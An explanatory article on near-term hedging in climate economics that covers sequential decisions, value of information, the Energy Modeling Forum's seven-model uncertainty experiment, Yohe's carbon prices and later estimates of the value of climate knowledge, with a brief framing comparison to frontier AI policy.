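# Near-term hedging in climate economics and what a comparable hedge on frontier AI would involve

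## How a hedge works when information will arrive later

In climate economics, a hedge is a limited and costly step that a society takes now so that it can deal with a bad outcome at lower cost later if the danger proves real. Economists took up the idea in the early 1990s, when governments had to decide how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions without knowing whether warming would be mild or ruinous. They built computer models that combined the economy and the climate, assumed a date when the uncertainty would be resolved, and worked out what to do before then. Many concluded that governments should make a modest cut immediately and decide again after that date. Governments and companies now face a similar decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Precautions take time and money today, experts disagree about the size of the danger, and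 better evidence may arrive within years.

### Acting, waiting and revising

Public debate about climate has often treated the decision as a choice between acting and waiting. *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster, 2000) describes the two fears behind this debate, that harsh emissions cuts may prove unnecessary and that the world may regret having done too little. The George W. Bush administration wanted to delay mandatory cuts for at least a decade while the science was incomplete, according to *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods* (Webster, 2008).

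No government has to settle a century of climate policy at once. Governments will have to revise any cuts they adopt now as the science improves, and Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, made this point early on. As Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008) put it in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, the only decision needed today is what to do today. A government that starts small can later speed up or stop. Doing nothing is also a decision, and it leaves later governments less time to catch up. The first step doesn't have to be a cut in emissions. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, preferred research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries.

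In *Sequential climate change policy*, Parson and Karwat (2011) argue that decisions need to be revisable because inertia and uncertainty act together. Planners facing only inertia could set the full schedule of cuts today and follow it, while those facing only uncertainty could respond to each year's conditions without acting in advance. When both are present, planners have to start taking precautions before they know whether they are necessary, and some will turn out to be mistakes.

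### A worked example

Suppose that with chance p a danger is real, and that the world will then need 10 units of precaution in total. Otherwise it needs none. The world can take some of those units now, before the truth comes out, and the rest later. A first step of x units costs x squared. If the danger is real, the remaining 10 − x units cost their own square. The squares stand for the price of haste: a stage twice as large costs four times as much, as it might if a country had to scrap power stations with decades of life left in them. The expected cost of starting with x is therefore

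x² + p(10 − x)².

A small increase in precaution now adds cost at the rate 2x and reduces expected later cost at the rate 2p(10 − x). The best first step makes these rates equal, which gives x = 10p/(1 + p). If p is 0.2, x is 1.67. Planners who were certain of the danger would do 5 now and 5 later, so the best first step under this uncertainty is a third as large as theirs.

| Policy at p = 0.2 | First step | Total cost if the danger is real | Total cost if it is not | Expected cost |
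|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Hedge | 1.67 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| Act as though the danger were certain | 5 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Know the truth before starting | 5 or 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

If the only policies were waiting and acting as though the danger were certain, the better choice would switch at p = 1/3, where each has an expected cost of 33.3. At that probability, the best hedge, 2.5 units, has an expected cost of 25. Supporters of the two policies can therefore have equally strong cases against each other, even though both policies cost a third more than the hedge between them.

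The hedge is also larger than the odds alone would suggest. One fifth of 5 is 1, but the best step is 1.67, because a late rush costs so much per unit that it counts for more than its probability. The hedge will look wrong in hindsight either way. Four times in five, the 2.8 spent on it will prove unnecessary, and one time in five, a first step of 5 would have been better. Householders accept the same thing when they buy fire insurance, and Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026) presents the economist Charles Manski's version of this comparison. However, insurance pays out money after a loss, whereas this kind of hedge makes the later response cheaper.

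### What it is worth to know, and to be able to change course

In the example, planners choose under uncertainty, find out the truth later, and then choose again. Economists call this order act then learn, and they compare it with learn then act, in which planners know the truth before the first choice. Planners who learn first spend 50 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, for an expected cost of 10. Those who hedge expect to spend 16.7. The difference, 6.7, is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that planners should pay today for a study that would settle the question completely. Value of information is the broader term for the fall in expected cost when planners know a fact before they decide, even if it settles only part of the question.

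For a single decision-maker, this value is never negative because, as Parson and Karwat note, learning first always leads to an outcome at least as good. In the example, it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where there is nothing to learn, and peaks at about 8.6 when p is near 0.41.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If the planners had to fix the whole schedule today and insisted on being prepared for the danger, they would commit to 5 units now and 5 later, at a cost of 50 whatever they later learned. The option to cancel the second instalment, and the smaller start it allows, reduce the expected cost to 16.7. The option value is the difference, 33.3.

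In climate policy, acting too early and acting too late can both be hard to undo. A society that builds expensive low-carbon plant too early cannot get its money back, and one that emits too much cannot quickly take the gas out of the air. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, contrasts this with the older case of a dam in an unspoiled valley, the sort of project to which Arrow, Fisher and Henry's 1974 work on irreversible choices applied, where both kinds of permanence favour waiting. Ha-Duong defines option value more narrowly than above, as the amount by which the apparent extra cost of early cuts, relative to a path close to business as usual, falls once planners allow for a revision in 2020. In the cases the paper covers, this was about half of the apparent extra cost.

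### From two squares to a model of the world

The published studies replace the two squares with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins a simple economy to a simple climate to compare policies. The model in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (Yohe 1996) is typical. Capital, labour and energy produce the world's output. Burning fossil fuel adds carbon to the atmosphere, the carbon traps heat, and the warming destroys a share of output that grows with the square of the temperature rise. The damage equations come from DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model of the economist William Nordhaus. The model represents policy as a carbon price, the tax per tonne that would bring about a given amount of abatement (cuts in emissions below what they would otherwise be). Prices in studies from the 1990s are per tonne of carbon, which is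 equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Most integrated assessment models could not handle act then learn. Some, Parson and Karwat explain, chose each period's policy using only current rates of return as a guide to the future. Others fixed the entire path, often for 100 to 300 years, in a single calculation, so policy could not respond to new information. A hedging study needs at least two decision dates with new information arriving between them. Yohe put the decisions in 1995 and 2020 and assumed that all uncertainty was resolved by the second date.

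These models generously assume that the knowledge is free and arrives complete and on time. Parson and Karwat warn that real learning can be slow, and that new findings can even move scientists further from the truth for years, as happened with projections of ozone loss. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026), the event that reveals the information comes at a random date rather than a fixed one. It becomes more likely as the planet warms, so part of the knowledge arrives only along with the harm.

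### Why accumulation makes timing matter

The ten units in the example make sense only for a problem that accumulates. Economists call carbon dioxide a stock pollutant because its effect depends on the total in the air, where it stays for a very long time. Noise is a flow pollutant because its harm ends when the noise does. If the danger were noise, cutting it now would not reduce the cuts that people might need to make in twenty years. The later cost in the bad case would be 100 whatever the first step was, so the best first step, as a hedge, would be zero.

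Each tonne of carbon dioxide that the world avoids emitting now is a tonne it need not avoid later. Barnett and colleagues use the approximation, standard in climate science, that warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, so any temperature limit implies a fixed carbon budget, which delay uses up. Ha-Duong judged in 1998 that holding the concentration to 400 parts per million had already become unrealistic, and that on the trends of the time holding it to 450 would become unrealistic within a couple of decades.

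Lags make this worse. New policies take years to change what people build and buy, emissions take years to change the concentration, and temperature responds slowly because the oceans absorb a great deal of heat. According to Parson and Karwat, even extreme measures might take decades to visibly affect the climate, so a government that waited for plain evidence of harm would face decades of further warming.

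Slow change in the stock also favours patience, because if the stock is large and changes slowly, no single decade of emissions matters very much. Ha-Duong estimated that the most extreme cuts then under discussion would lower the concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, when the expected level was about 400 and the pre-industrial level had been about 280. The strength of the case for starting early because emissions accumulate therefore depends on how costly it is to catch up, which the squared terms represent in the example.

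### How discounting shrinks later harm

Much of the harm from a tonne of carbon emitted today falls on people who will live decades or centuries from now. Economists convert it into today's money by discounting, which shrinks each future amount by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, harm worth $100 in 25 years counts as $48 today, and the same harm in 100 years counts as about $5. Yohe applies 3 per cent for impatience alone and adds the growth rate of consumption per head, on the reasoning that a dollar matters less to richer people. With growth of 1.5 per cent, the $100 of harm a century away shrinks to about $1.20. The impatience part of the rate is contentious because it gives people less weight merely for living later.

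Discounting makes the best hedge smaller. If the second stage of the worked example lies 25 years off, as it did for Yohe, a 3 per cent discount rate multiplies its cost by 0.48. The best first step then falls from 1.67 units to 0.87 at p = 0.2, and from 5 to 3.2 if planners are certain of the danger. Disagreement about the discount rate can therefore change the recommended first step as much as disagreement about the odds of disaster.

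The carbon price in these models comes from the same procedure. The tax on one extra tonne should equal the total harm it does in all later years, with each year's harm discounted and reduced by the share of the carbon that has left the air.

### What "moderate" means

Manne and Richels (1995), in *The Greenhouse Debate*, described policy makers' task as balancing the risks of waiting against those of acting too soon. Economists of the period called the result "modest". In Yohe's base case, 3 degrees of warming costs 1.6 per cent of world output. Yohe added a 5 per cent chance that the true figure was about 12.5 per cent.

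On the median path for emissions, the best price without the bad case was $1.74 per tonne of carbon in 2000, $4.18 in 2010 and $8.07 in 2020, in 1990 dollars. A one in twenty chance of the bad case raised these prices to $4.09, $9.93 and $18.49, the last of which is about $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Had planners known in 1995 that the bad case was true, the 2020 price would have been about $60. The one in twenty chance therefore moved the 2020 price a fifth of the way from the mild case to the bad one. The squares in the worked example produce the same leaning towards early effort. Planners learn in 2020 which case is true, and by 2030 the price falls to about $11 if the news is good or rises to about $89 if it is bad. Perfect information in 1995 would have been worth $19.7 billion, nearly 0.1 per cent of world output in 1990.

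A moderate hedge in this literature is a small carbon price that starts at once and rises, though not every model supported even that. In the 2008 paper, Webster surveyed the studies up to 2002 and found that they generally called for very little or no near-term reduction, since governments could tighten policy later if the news was bad. Three years later, Parson and Karwat wrote that every multi-period study still justified some immediate action. The two findings are closer than they sound, because a very small reduction is still some action, but they would give a finance minister rather different impressions. Barnett and colleagues, whose models allow for deep uncertainty and large research projects, find that substantial responses are justified from the outset.

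A detail of the cost function can determine whether the best first step is small or zero. In DICE, and in the model of Barnett and colleagues, the first tonnes of abatement cost next to nothing, so some early cut in emissions is nearly always worthwhile. The worked example has the same property. Adding a flat charge of 5 for every unit of precaution, whenever the world takes it, reduces the best first step at one chance in five from 1.67 to zero.

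## Manne and Richels and the 1996 comparison of climate models

Alan Manne, an economist at Stanford University, and Richard Richels, of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the American electricity industry, described early emission cuts as insurance. They published an article called *Buying greenhouse insurance* (Manne and Richels, 1991) and a book of the same name in 1992. Over the next few years they turned the comparison into a calculation, and Manne then helped to organise an experiment in which seven modelling teams did the same calculation with the same odds.

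### Emission cuts as insurance

Around 1990, governments were discussing fixed physical targets for greenhouse gases without much idea of what the targets would cost. In their book *Buying greenhouse insurance*, Manne and Richels used a model called Global 2100 to estimate what it would cost each region to limit carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. They repeated the estimates under different assumptions about energy supply and conservation, and worked out what countries might gain by trading emission rights. They concluded that cutting emissions was not the only policy response to climate change.

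Global 2100 dealt with the cost of limits. Someone buying insurance also needs to know how large the loss might be, so Manne and Richels built MERGE, short for Model for Evaluating Regional and Global Effects of greenhouse gas reduction policies. In their 1995 paper, they compared the emissions path that gives the greatest net benefit with paths that keep the concentration of gases below a limit chosen to leave an ample margin of safety. In the last part of the paper, they looked for a hedge for planners who do not know which world they are in.

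MERGE represented each energy technology separately, with the date it would become available. It also assumed that equipment, such as a coal plant, could not be converted into something else once built. This matters for hedging because it makes a sudden change of course expensive.

Manne compared the planner with a driver on a foggy road. The driver wants to arrive quickly, but the sensible speed depends on how far ahead the driver can see and how fast the car can turn or stop. Brakes sometimes fail, but nobody drives slowly enough to be safe if they do. Reasonable drivers may still disagree about how thick the fog is and how reliable the brakes are.

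### Seven models and one experiment

When each team chose its own catastrophe, the probability of it and the date when the uncertainty would be resolved, nobody could tell whether two hedges differed because of the models or because of these assumptions. The Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford programme in which separate teams run their models on the same cases, addressed this problem in its fourteenth study. The work on uncertainty used seven models: MERGE; Nordhaus's DICE; Yohe's Connecticut model; a model by Hammitt; DIAM, on which Ha-Duong worked; CETA, by Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg; and SLICE, by Charles Kolstad. According to Yohe, the forum's working group on uncertainty designed the extreme cases in May 1995, and Nordhaus and Manne set them out in a memo.

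The group wanted uncertainties that could change decisions before 2020, that policy makers would understand, and on which experts had already given numerical opinions. Economic growth failed the first test, because faster growth adds much to emissions late in the century but little before 2020. The two that passed were climate sensitivity and damage. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Damage is the share of world output that 3 degrees of warming would destroy, including harm to things that nobody buys or sells.

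For both climate sensitivity and damage, the group used a survey of experts and defined the bad case as the average of the worst 5 per cent of the distribution. The median expert put climate sensitivity at 2.8 degrees, and the average of the worst 5 per cent was 5.1, so each team added the difference, 2.3 degrees, to its model's usual value. For damage, the median was 1.75 per cent of output and the average of the worst 5 per cent was 13.6 per cent, so each team multiplied its usual value by 7.8. In Yohe's model, these changes raised climate sensitivity from 2.5 to 4.8 degrees and produced the 12.5 per cent loss in the high-damage case.

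These are unlucky outcomes that experts thought possible, though not the worst imaginable. The damage figure also depends on the assumption that opinion follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. Nobody had observed 3 degrees of warming under modern conditions, so all the probabilities were judgements.

The teams then ran a mild case with normal values, a case with high sensitivity only, a case with high damage only, and a doubly bad case with both. High sensitivity and high damage each had a probability of 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400.

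Each team solved the problem both as learn then act and as act then learn. In the act-then-learn runs, the uncertainty was resolved just after 2020. These runs included only the mild case and the doubly bad one, with odds of 399 to 1 in favor of the mild case.

When planners knew from the start which case they faced, emissions in the mild case rose throughout the twenty-first century, on average across the models. High sensitivity alone changed this surprisingly little, and emissions still rose for fifty years. Only high damage made it worthwhile to stabilise or reduce global emissions within a few decades. The carbon price for 2000 was about $10 a tonne in the mild case and about ten times that when both sensitivity and damage were high.

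When the true case was not known until 2020, the average hedging path was very close to the path for the mild case. It was not efficient in any of the seven models to stabilise global emissions before 2020. Most of the models gave a carbon price of between $5 and $10 a tonne in 2000, rising afterwards. The price fell if the news in 2020 was good and jumped above $100 if it was bad, exceeding $1,000 in some models. Only CETA had a price ceiling, because it assumed that unlimited carbon-free energy would become available at $465.

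The hedge is close to the mild path largely because bad news is so unlikely. Just before the news arrives, the best carbon price should be about the average of the two prices that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. Even if the price after bad news is $1,000, a one-in-400 chance of it adds only $2.50 to the price before the news.

The models disagreed more about emissions than about the near-term price. Before 2020, emissions rose modestly in DIAM and substantially in DICE. After good news, emissions kept rising in every model, although they eventually levelled off or fell in MERGE and SLICE. After bad news, emissions stabilised from the middle of the century in DICE, SLICE and the Connecticut model, and fell to almost zero by 2100 in the other four, including MERGE. The seven teams therefore nearly agreed on what to do in 2000, but held very different views of how fast the world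 could abandon fossil fuels if it had to.

### Yohe's prices

Yohe went beyond the common instructions by hedging against each bad case separately and by asking what would happen if high sensitivity and high damage always came together, which would raise the chance of both from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent. The table gives the results for the median path of emissions, in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon. In the first row, planners know that the mild case is true.

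| Feared case and its chance | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030, good news | 2030, bad news | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 4.18 | 8.07 | 11.46 | – | – |
| High sensitivity, 5% | 2.32 | 5.45 | 9.02 | 11.41 | 23.28 | $0.7 billion |
| Both, 0.25% | 2.86 | 6.92 | 13.71 | 11.08 | 210.49 | $5.29 billion |
| High damage, 5% | 4.09 | 9.93 | 18.49 | 10.85 | 89.48 | $19.7 billion |
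| Both, 5% | 5.10 | 12.40 | 24.98 | 10.59 | 200.47 | $91.3 billion |

The price for 2020 is about $8 per tonne of carbon without a hedge. It is $14 when planners allow for a one in 400 chance of both extremes, $18 for a 5 per cent chance of high damage, and $25 for a 5 per cent chance of both. The $25 price is equivalent to about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

By Yohe's figures, the world emits 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020 with no policy, up from 5.9 billion in 1990. The best policy for the mild case lowers the 2020 figure by 5 per cent. If the mild case turns out to be true, the hedges at $14, $18 and $25 lower it by 10, 12 and 16 per cent. Under the largest hedge, emissions still grow by nearly half between 1990 and 2020. Planners who knew in 1995 that both extremes were true would have charged $121 in 2020 and held emissions at their 1990 level.

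The price changes direction sharply in 2020. Good news brings it back to about $11 by 2030, slightly below the level it would have reached if nobody had worried. Bad news about both extremes pushes it above $200, compared with the $163 that planners would have charged in 2030 had they known all along. The price is higher because starting late leaves more carbon in the air, so each further tonne does more harm. In that case, emissions fall by a third between 2020 and 2030, from 9 to 6 billion tonnes, and the world warms by 2.2 degrees between 1990 and 2100, compared with 3.3 degrees if nobody acts.

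A more sensitive climate warms more, but at normal damage rates the extra warming costs little, so the hedge against high sensitivity alone is worth less than a dollar in 2020. Once the true sensitivity is known, the price keeps rising in either case, but more slowly if sensitivity is low.

These hedges are larger than the weighting rule would produce. The two prices for 2030, weighted by their odds, average $11.58 for the 0.25 per cent chance of both extremes, $14.78 for high damage and $20.08 for the 5 per cent chance of both extremes. Yohe's prices for 2020 are all higher, although carbon prices in such models normally rise over a decade. One reason may be that Yohe did not solve for a full optimum. Decision makers in the Connecticut model instead set each year's tax from their current estimate of the harm a tonne of emissions will do.

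The hedges also look like simple blends of the price paths that planners would follow if they knew the truth. In 2000, 2010 and 2020, the price for the 0.25 per cent chance lies about 5 per cent of the way from the mild path to the bad one. For high damage it lies 20 per cent of the way, and for the 5 per cent chance of both extremes, 15 per cent. If Yohe tested blends in steps of five percentage points, $14 was the smallest hedge the method could produce. A 0.25 per cent chance probably doesn't justify raising the price by 70 per cent, and the other figures are probably somewhat high too.

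### How much the future path of emissions matters

Yohe also repeated the exercise for seven possible futures without climate policy, chosen to represent the whole range of 81 combinations of population growth, progress in energy supply, fossil fuel depletion and the ease of switching fuels. Their emissions in 2100 run from 7.8 to 59.9 billion tonnes of carbon.

The hedge varies much less. Against a 5 per cent chance of high damage, the 2020 price is $17 in the lowest-emissions scenario and $28 in the highest. The 2000 price ranges only from $3.50 to $5.26. A government setting a price in 2000 therefore had little need to settle the arguments about energy use in 2100, which took up much of the debate at the time.

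Perfect information in 1995 is worth about $5 billion for the doubly bad case, which has a 0.25 per cent chance, and about $20 billion for high damage. If the two extremes always occur together, the value rises to $91 billion, or 0.43 per cent of world output in 1990. The bad case is then twenty times as likely, but the value of the information rises only about seventeenfold, because planners who expect more trouble also prepare for it.

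High sensitivity on its own gives a value of only $0.7 billion, so in this model research that established sensitivity alone would have been worth little, while research on damage would have been worth a good deal. Yohe found that these values generally rise with emissions and with the ease of switching from fossil to other fuels. When switching is easy, a carbon price changes behaviour a great deal, so a mistaken price does more harm. Nordhaus and the economist David Popp used another model, PRICE, to study a similar question about earlier knowledge.

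The difference between $5 billion and $91 billion comes entirely from the link between sensitivity and damage, which the surveys did not address. Yohe thought a strong link was hard to explain and advised planning for high damage alone. That would mean a tax of $3.50 to $5 in 2000, $9.50 to $12 in 2010 and $17 to $19 in 2020. A 1 per cent chance of high sensitivity and high damage together leads to nearly the same taxes as a 5 per cent chance of high damage alone.

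### Why the answer came out modest

Yohe did the exercise partly because earlier studies had found little support for vigorous emissions cuts, and some researchers worried that those studies had missed something important. He included the extreme cases to capture what might be missing. They doubled or tripled the carbon price, but even tripling a price of $8 gives only $24, which is still small.

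Planners lose little by waiting to learn more, provided that they can cut emissions quickly afterwards, partly because the stock of carbon dioxide changes slowly. In Yohe's median future, the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2020 is 429 parts per million without any policy and 420 with the largest hedge. The difference in temperature is 0.04 degrees.

Whether emissions can be cut quickly depends on inertia, the time and money it takes to replace power stations, vehicles and buildings. In the Connecticut model, firms choose their fuels again each year according to price, and a tax never leaves a plant idle. This makes cutting emissions by a third in ten years much easier in the model than it would be in practice. DIAM, which is built around inertia, was the model in which emissions rose least before 2020.

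In 2001 the IPCC's Working Group III, the part of the United Nations climate panel that assesses ways to limit emissions, used a different DIAM experiment to illustrate how inertia and uncertainty act together. Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that the world would have to limit carbon dioxide to 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, with equal probability, and would learn in 2020 which limit applied. Early emissions cuts were then valuable, because without them the world might reach 450 parts per million before it could transform its energy system.

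The result also depends on treating the ceiling as binding at any cost. As the IPCC noted, if governments might choose a limit of 450 parts per million in 2020, earlier decisions have to keep that limit within reach, however expensive that is. The forum's experiment had no ceiling, so planners who learned in 2020 that they were in the doubly bad case could accept some of the harm and balance the rest against the cost of cuts. Allowing some harm makes the early hedge smaller, and so does giving the bad case a chance of one in 400 instead of one in three.

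The damage estimates supported the same conclusion. *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1994) collected the papers from a workshop held near Vienna in October 1993, where Manne and Richels presented MERGE with the economist Robert Mendelsohn. Ferenc Toth, who wrote the opening review, found that the combined models "justify only modest outlays" to slow climate change. Most damage estimates were between 1 and 4 per cent of output.

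Toth doubted the basis for this. The models tracked average temperature, although droughts and storms in vulnerable places do much of the harm. They included very little about the value of ecosystems and had difficulty with sudden changes, while new ice-core analyses suggested that rapid shifts had been common in the Earth's past. The forum's high-damage case partly answers these objections, since its 12.5 per cent loss is far above the usual range. In Yohe's model, however, damage still rises smoothly with temperature, so no single tonne of carbon can set off a collapse.

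Although the price was modest, the forum recommended a carbon tax that started at once and then rose. It also recommended further research to narrow the uncertainty about climate and its effects, and energy research aimed at conservation and cheap low-carbon supply. Some conservation would pay for itself, though how much would become clear only over the following decades. As in the 1992 book, immediate emission cuts were one measure among several.

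### The 2015 version of MERGE

Over the next two decades, most work on the cost of climate policy followed governments in taking a target as given. Researchers estimated the cost of reaching 550 parts per million, then 450, then 2 degrees, usually assuming perfect foresight. Blanford (2014), in *Climate Risk Management Analysis with MERGE*, proposed returning to the older question of how much to do in the coming two decades. A year later, Geoffrey Blanford and his colleagues at EPRI and elsewhere pointed out that a fixed target treats harm below it as irrelevant to the decision and harm above it as infinite.

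In *Climate Policy as Risk Management* (2015), Blanford, Diaz and colleagues, including Richels, built a version of MERGE that could answer this question. They modelled the world as a single region to keep the calculation manageable, but retained the detail about power stations and long-lived investment, which they considered critical for hedging.

The new version has nine cases instead of one mild case and one bad case. They combine three values of climate sensitivity (1.5, 3 and 6 degrees) with three damage curves. The low curve is similar to that of FUND (another integrated assessment model), the middle one comes from DICE, and the high one is based on the economist Martin Weitzman's work. For both sensitivity and damage, the low and high values each have a 20 per cent chance and the middle one 60 per cent. The team treated the two uncertainties as independent, so the chance of high sensitivity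 with high damage is 4 per cent, sixteen times the forum's figure. The team described these probabilities as illustrative.

Planners now learn in stages instead of on a single date. After 2030, they find out whether climate sensitivity is low, and after 2040, they can tell a middle value from a high one. These dates draw on research into how quickly observations could determine the sensitivity. Planners learn about damage later, in some cases only after 2090. They learn about it sooner if the climate is more sensitive, because they cannot see how severe the worst damage is until the world has warmed by about 3 degrees.

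Blanford and colleagues found that the best hedge cuts emissions in the near term and leads to a different mix of power stations in 2020 and 2030 from the one planners would choose with perfect foresight or a 2-degree target. The deep cuts still come only after planners have confirmed the worst case. The pattern of the 1990s therefore holds even with much less favourable odds, a slower timetable for learning and a model in which capital is hard to replace. EPRI's *CO2 Mitigation for Climate Risk Management* presents the method as a way to show what different beliefs about long-term risk imply for decisions today, and does not claim to have found the right carbon price.

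In the 2014 version, Blanford also considered a world that follows the cheapest path to 4 degrees, with its small early cuts, until 2030 and then discovers that the climate sensitivity is 4.5 degrees. By then, the model can no longer hold warming to 2 degrees at any cost. Planners who weigh harm against expense may accept this, as they do in the forum's experiment. A government that has promised to stay below 2 degrees would need a much larger hedge before 2030.

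## Nordhaus and Popp on the value of earlier climate knowledge

The Stanford teams assumed a fixed date on which uncertainty about climate change would be resolved, then looked for the best policy before it. Governments have some influence over that date because they fund much of the research, so William Nordhaus and David Popp estimated how much the world would gain from resolving the uncertainty a year sooner. Their estimate was fairly small, and some later ones are thousands of times larger.

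### How DICE reaches a low price

Nordhaus and Popp built on DICE. In a review of one of Nordhaus's later books, the legal scholar David Weisbach described DICE as a simple model that treats the world as one region and represents its economy with a handful of equations. Unlike most other modelling groups, Nordhaus publishes his computer code.

In DICE, cutting emissions is an investment in which people give up some consumption now for a cooler climate later. A cut is worthwhile only if it earns as much as other uses of the money. The carbon price starts low because most of the harm comes decades later and is discounted. It rises because each further bit of warming does more harm than the last, and because the same percentage loss is more money in a richer world. In Yohe's base case, the first degree of warming costs 0.2 per cent of output and the third costs 0.9 per cent.

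In the 1994 version, the cost of abatement is proportional to the share of emissions cut raised to the power 2.887, so halving emissions costs about a hundred times as much as cutting them by a tenth.

In *Managing the Global Commons* (1994), Nordhaus replaced the best guess for each important parameter with a range of possible values. This roughly doubled the optimal carbon tax and raised the optimal cut in emissions by slightly less than half.

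A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If the climate is twice as sensitive as expected, each tonne causes twice the warming in a world that has already warmed twice as much, so it does four times the harm. If the climate is half as sensitive, the tonne does a quarter of the harm. When both cases are equally likely, the average harm is 2.1 times the best guess, even though the best guess has not changed. The cut rises less than the tax because the cost of the last tonne cut grows with nearly the square of the total cut. If total cost grows with the cut to the power of 2.887, doubling the tax increases the cut by 44 per cent.

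### PRICE and the value of a year

In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used PRICE, a probabilistic extension of Nordhaus's earlier models, to estimate the value of better information about various geophysical and economic processes.

Calculations of this kind start from possible states of the world, each with a probability. A state is one complete set of values for the uncertain parameters, such as a sensitive climate with low damage and cheap abatement. The number of states grows quickly as parameters are added. Peck and Teisberg (1996), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information with Stochastic Losses from Global Warming*, gave three parameters a high and a low value each, which made eight states.

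The modeller then solves the act-then-learn problem for a chosen date of learning. Planners follow one emissions path for all the states until that date, then switch to the best path for the true state. Solving it again with an earlier date gives a better expected result, and the improvement in dollars is the value of the earlier knowledge. To value research on one parameter, the modeller lets planners learn only that parameter.

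Nordhaus and Popp estimated the value of information in five different ways, for all the uncertain parameters together and for single ones. The method matters because the value depends on what planners would have done without the information. In the worked example with a one in five chance of danger, complete knowledge at the start is worth 6.7 to planners who would otherwise hedge and learn later, and 40 to planners who would otherwise commit to the full precautions and never revise them.

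In their published paper, Nordhaus and Popp estimated that each year by which uncertainty is resolved earlier is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. Their working paper of March 1996 had given a range of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Even $2 billion is only about 0.01 per cent of world output in 1990. Yohe's calculation gives a similar yearly value, since $19.7 billion for learning about high damage in 1995 instead of 2020 averages $0.8 billion a year.

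The estimated value of earlier knowledge is small partly because a moderately wrong policy still achieves most of the possible net benefit. If the cost of precaution rises with the square of the amount taken, planners who take half the ideal amount get three quarters of the possible net benefit. Planners who are already hedging make smaller mistakes than that in most states of the world, and one more year of such mistakes costs little.

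The NASA scientist Bruce Wielicki puts American federal spending on climate science at about $2 billion a year, which has hardly changed in 25 years, adjusted for inflation. By Nordhaus and Popp's estimate of the value of earlier knowledge, a year of that spending would have to produce the answers one or two years sooner to pay for itself. That is a lot to expect, although the research also has other uses, such as helping farmers and cities adapt.

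### Why climate science ranked lower

Nordhaus and Popp found that the two most important unknowns were the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions. Resolving both would provide 75 per cent of the value of better knowledge. The rest would come from resolving other unknowns, including how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

The expert surveys behind the Stanford experiment suggest one reason. In the worst 5 per cent of opinion, damage was 7.8 times its median, while climate sensitivity was only 1.8 times its median. Sensitivity counts twice in the harm done by a tonne, so the 1.8 should be squared, but the result is 3.2, still less than half of 7.8. Experts therefore disagreed more about damage than about sensitivity, which is consistent with Yohe's low value for knowing the sensitivity alone.

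Abatement cost matters because it determines how much planners should cut emissions at any given carbon price. If they misjudge it, they waste money now, before discounting has reduced the loss.

The ranking measures how much an answer would be worth but not whether research can provide one. Nobody can observe the damage from 3 degrees of warming before it happens, but better instruments can narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. Climate science could therefore still be the better use of research money.

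Later work gives uncertainty about the climate more weight. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) cites a 2018 study in which uncertainty about climate sensitivity and uncertainty about damage had similar effects worldwide. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) uses DICE with a newer climate component. In a scenario where warming temporarily exceeds 1.5 degrees, uncertainty about the climate alone spread the social cost of carbon, the total harm done by one more tonne, over a fivefold range.

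The ranking changes if governments have promised to stay below a fixed temperature. Damage estimates then have no effect on the decision, and climate sensitivity determines how much the world may still emit. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* studies this case. Planners who never learn the sensitivity have to cut emissions as far as they can, in case it is high. With a 2 degree limit, learning about it along the way was worth $3.3 trillion a year, or about 2.2 per cent of output, and knowing it from the start was worth $5.9 trillion. Full information was worth about 4.5 times as much under a 2 degree limit as under a 2.5 degree one. Most of the value comes from avoiding precautions that a strict limit would otherwise require.

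### Peck and Teisberg

Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg studied the same question a few years before Nordhaus and Popp. In *Global Warming Uncertainties and the Value of Information* (1993), they put their CETA model into a simple decision tree. According to their *Summary of global warming uncertainties and the value of information* (1994), eventually resolving the uncertainty was worth a great deal compared with research budgets. Knowing the cost of warming was nearly as important as knowing its extent, so they ranked climate science higher than Nordhaus and Popp did.

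Peck and Teisberg also found little extra value in knowing the answer immediately if it would arrive within about twenty years anyway, and concluded that there was time to design a research programme carefully. This agrees with Nordhaus and Popp's low figure for getting the answer a year earlier, although getting it eventually can still be worth a great deal.

These results assume that governments follow the best policy while they are uncertain. Peck and Teisberg considered the case where politics would produce a poor policy unless early knowledge prevented it. The benefit of learning early could then be up to a thousand times greater.

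### Estimates in the trillions

Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge published *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* in 2015. The transient climate response is the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, enough to double it. The traditional range was 1 to 2.8 degrees, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015). Hope used PAGE09, another integrated assessment model, and found that halving this range would be worth $10.3 trillion if emissions could respond by 2020, or $9.7 trillion if they could respond by 2030.

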